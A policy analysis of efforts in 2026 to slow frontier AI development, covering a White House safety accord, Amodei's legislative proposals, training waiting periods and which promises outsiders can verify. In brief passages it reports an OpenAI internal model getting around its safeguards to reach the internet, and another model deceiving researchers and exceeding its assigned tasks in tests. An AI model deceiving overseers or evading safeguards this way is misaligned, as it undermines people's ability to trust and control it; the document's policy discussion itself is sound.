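Companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration thinks the companies want to protect their position. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

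This suspicion is reasonable, but a slowdown doesn't always protect the leaders. It gives followers time to catch up, unless the same rules slow them too or make the frontier more expensive to reach. The legislation Amodei later proposed would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Small newcomers would be exempt at first, but would have to comply just as they became serious rivals, probably with less revenue than the leaders to cover the costs.

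Antitrust law also explains only part of the companies' inaction. Any of them could slow down or let in evaluators without an agreement, and Altman said OpenAI could address safety without an antitrust exemption. The law mainly discourages a joint limit on pace. If Congress imposed a limit, the companies would not have to agree on one.

### The White House accord

Trump chose a voluntary arrangement instead. On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI, together with executives of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four commitments:

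- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and that should keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor who also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord created no new legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

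None of the four commitments limits how fast a company can develop more capable models. The commitments could make a later slowdown easier if rivals trusted each other's auditors, but under the accord the auditors report to the company's own board. A rival would learn their findings only if the company published them.

The six signatories also do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which own much of the world's AI computing power, or any Chinese developer.

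In early December the six companies agreed on dates with a government task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December 31 each is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company can therefore meet the December requirement for an auditor by signing a contract, even if the audit has not started.

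### China and the incident hotline

Amodei set a limit on his own plan for democracies. In September he wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. By November he thought that lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the lead is nine months and the US government wants to keep three in reserve, American companies could slow down by six months in total. A single six-week delay by all of them would use a quarter of that.

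This calculation assumes that Chinese developers keep their speed when American ones slow down. A follower that only copied the leader would slow down soon after the leader did and could never overtake it. Chinese developers copy a good deal but also do their own research, so the real allowance is probably larger than calculated, though still limited.

During a Chinese state visit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the agreement and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. That hotline did not limit weapons, but less than two months later the two countries and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. The crisis may have led to both agreements, so the hotline did not necessarily lead to the test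 ban.

An AI hotline could help the two governments agree on how dangerous AI is, though it cannot show either one whether the other has slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the less worried of two rivals sets the pace. Shared accident reports might make that rival more worried. But each government decides what to report, and may hide an accident that would embarrass it or reveal what its models can do.

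### The November proposals

On November 30, in his second essay on pacing, Amodei turned to legislation. He proposed five requirements for frontier developers:

- They assess the risks of each frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, with the power to block training as well as release.
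- Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
- Developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Developers may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. The proposal came after midterm elections that will soon shift the balance of power in Washington, so the next Congress may be more receptive to it than the present one.

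Anthropic also announced measures of its own. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Parekh says this pause will last until the filters that block misuse improve. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and Nolan reports that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. Parekh says Amodei describes the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

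Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Lotz also reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained internet access.

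The most original measure is the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a government agency extend this. Researchers can use older models in the meantime, so the time lost depends on how much the new model would have helped. If it speeds up research by a factor of k, a wait of w days costs

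w(1 − 1/k)

days for each generation of models:

| The new model makes research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A developer therefore gives up more by waiting a fixed time as AI takes over more of the research, which is also when slowing down would matter most. It could weaken the rule by releasing many small improvements, none of which counted as advancing the frontier. It could also label capabilities research as safety work, which would be a problem for auditors of computing power too.

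### Are the steps too small?

The mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the 14-day waits in Anthropic's trial would gain little time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models remain before AI escapes human control, in which case the waits would add at most 84 days. That maximum assumes that research stops completely during each wait, and Häggström suspects that six generations is too many. By the same calculation, the 90-day waits in the proposed law would add up to about 18 months, so his criticism is much weaker against the law than against Anthropic's trial.

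Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do. Competition can explain this. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would set Anthropic back about six and a half weeks per generation, nearly as long as a typical model has recently held the lead. A 14-day wait would set it back one week. Häggström thinks refusing to act alone violates an obvious moral principle, that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so.

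This is part of a wider argument about whether developers should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Alexander, who wrote the essay on Moloch, has argued against SURA. Häggström, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, support it. Other critics distrust Anthropic itself. Days before it went public, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company.

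Amodei replies that stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable. He says authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

A comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) uses hypothetical odds to illustrate the case for continuing. Suppose things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds the decisive system and 60% of the time if a rival does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, continuing gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, while stopping gives 60% unless it changes what the others do. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90%, stopping is the better choice when it has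 more than a one in three chance of causing one.

The answer depends heavily on how safe Anthropic thinks its own system would be. If that system had only a 65% chance of going well, continuing would give a 62.5% chance of a good outcome, and stopping would be better if it had even a one in twelve chance of leading to a joint slowdown. Developers have strong reasons to overrate their own caution. As in Tan's model, two rivals that each believe they are safer can both feel obliged to race.

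### Investors and the fear of falling behind

The companies' plans to sell shares were another obstacle, because investors had paid for fast growth. OpenAI put off its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reports, while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic went ahead with its listing on November 19, raised $81 billion, and announced its delays 11 days later. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but investors might react differently if a delay made Anthropic lose customers.

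OpenAI's experience is the best evidence so far on whether a developer that holds back loses its place. In late September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. In internal tests it had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was one of the two leading models. OpenAI had given up a release and stayed at the frontier, which counts against the claim that no developer can hold back at all without falling behind. But it lost only a month or two, and Anthropic was about to delay its own training. A much longer delay by one company alone would be a harder test.

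### Which promises outsiders can check

| Promise | Date | Can outsiders check it? | Does it slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI take in outside evaluators | none for finishing; Anthropic has begun | partly, through what evaluators publish | no |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | until January at least | no, without inside access | yes, if it would otherwise have trained sooner |
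| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | after each frontier model | no, without inside access | slightly |
| Anthropic pauses general releases | none | yes | not by itself |
| Six companies form safety teams, hire auditors and announce timetables | December 31, 2026 | mostly, if they name the auditors | no |
| Six companies set minimum standards and aim for board reviews | January 31, 2027 | only what they publish | no |

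The promises that outsiders can check most easily do the least to slow development. The two that could slow research directly both come from Anthropic, and outsiders would have to rely on its evaluators or staff to learn whether it had kept them. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of training and was presenting the normal gap before the next as a delay. In December, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model well ahead of its public ones, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't confirm it. A third commenter answered that someone would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement.

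Releases continued after the September calls. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were out by November. Companies had finished much of the work on these models before September, so the launches don't show that anyone broke a promise. Still, the public record contains cancelled and postponed models but no measured slowdown in the frontier as a whole.

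Because public scores cover few unreleased models, the pause in general releases could also make Anthropic seem to have slowed more than it has.
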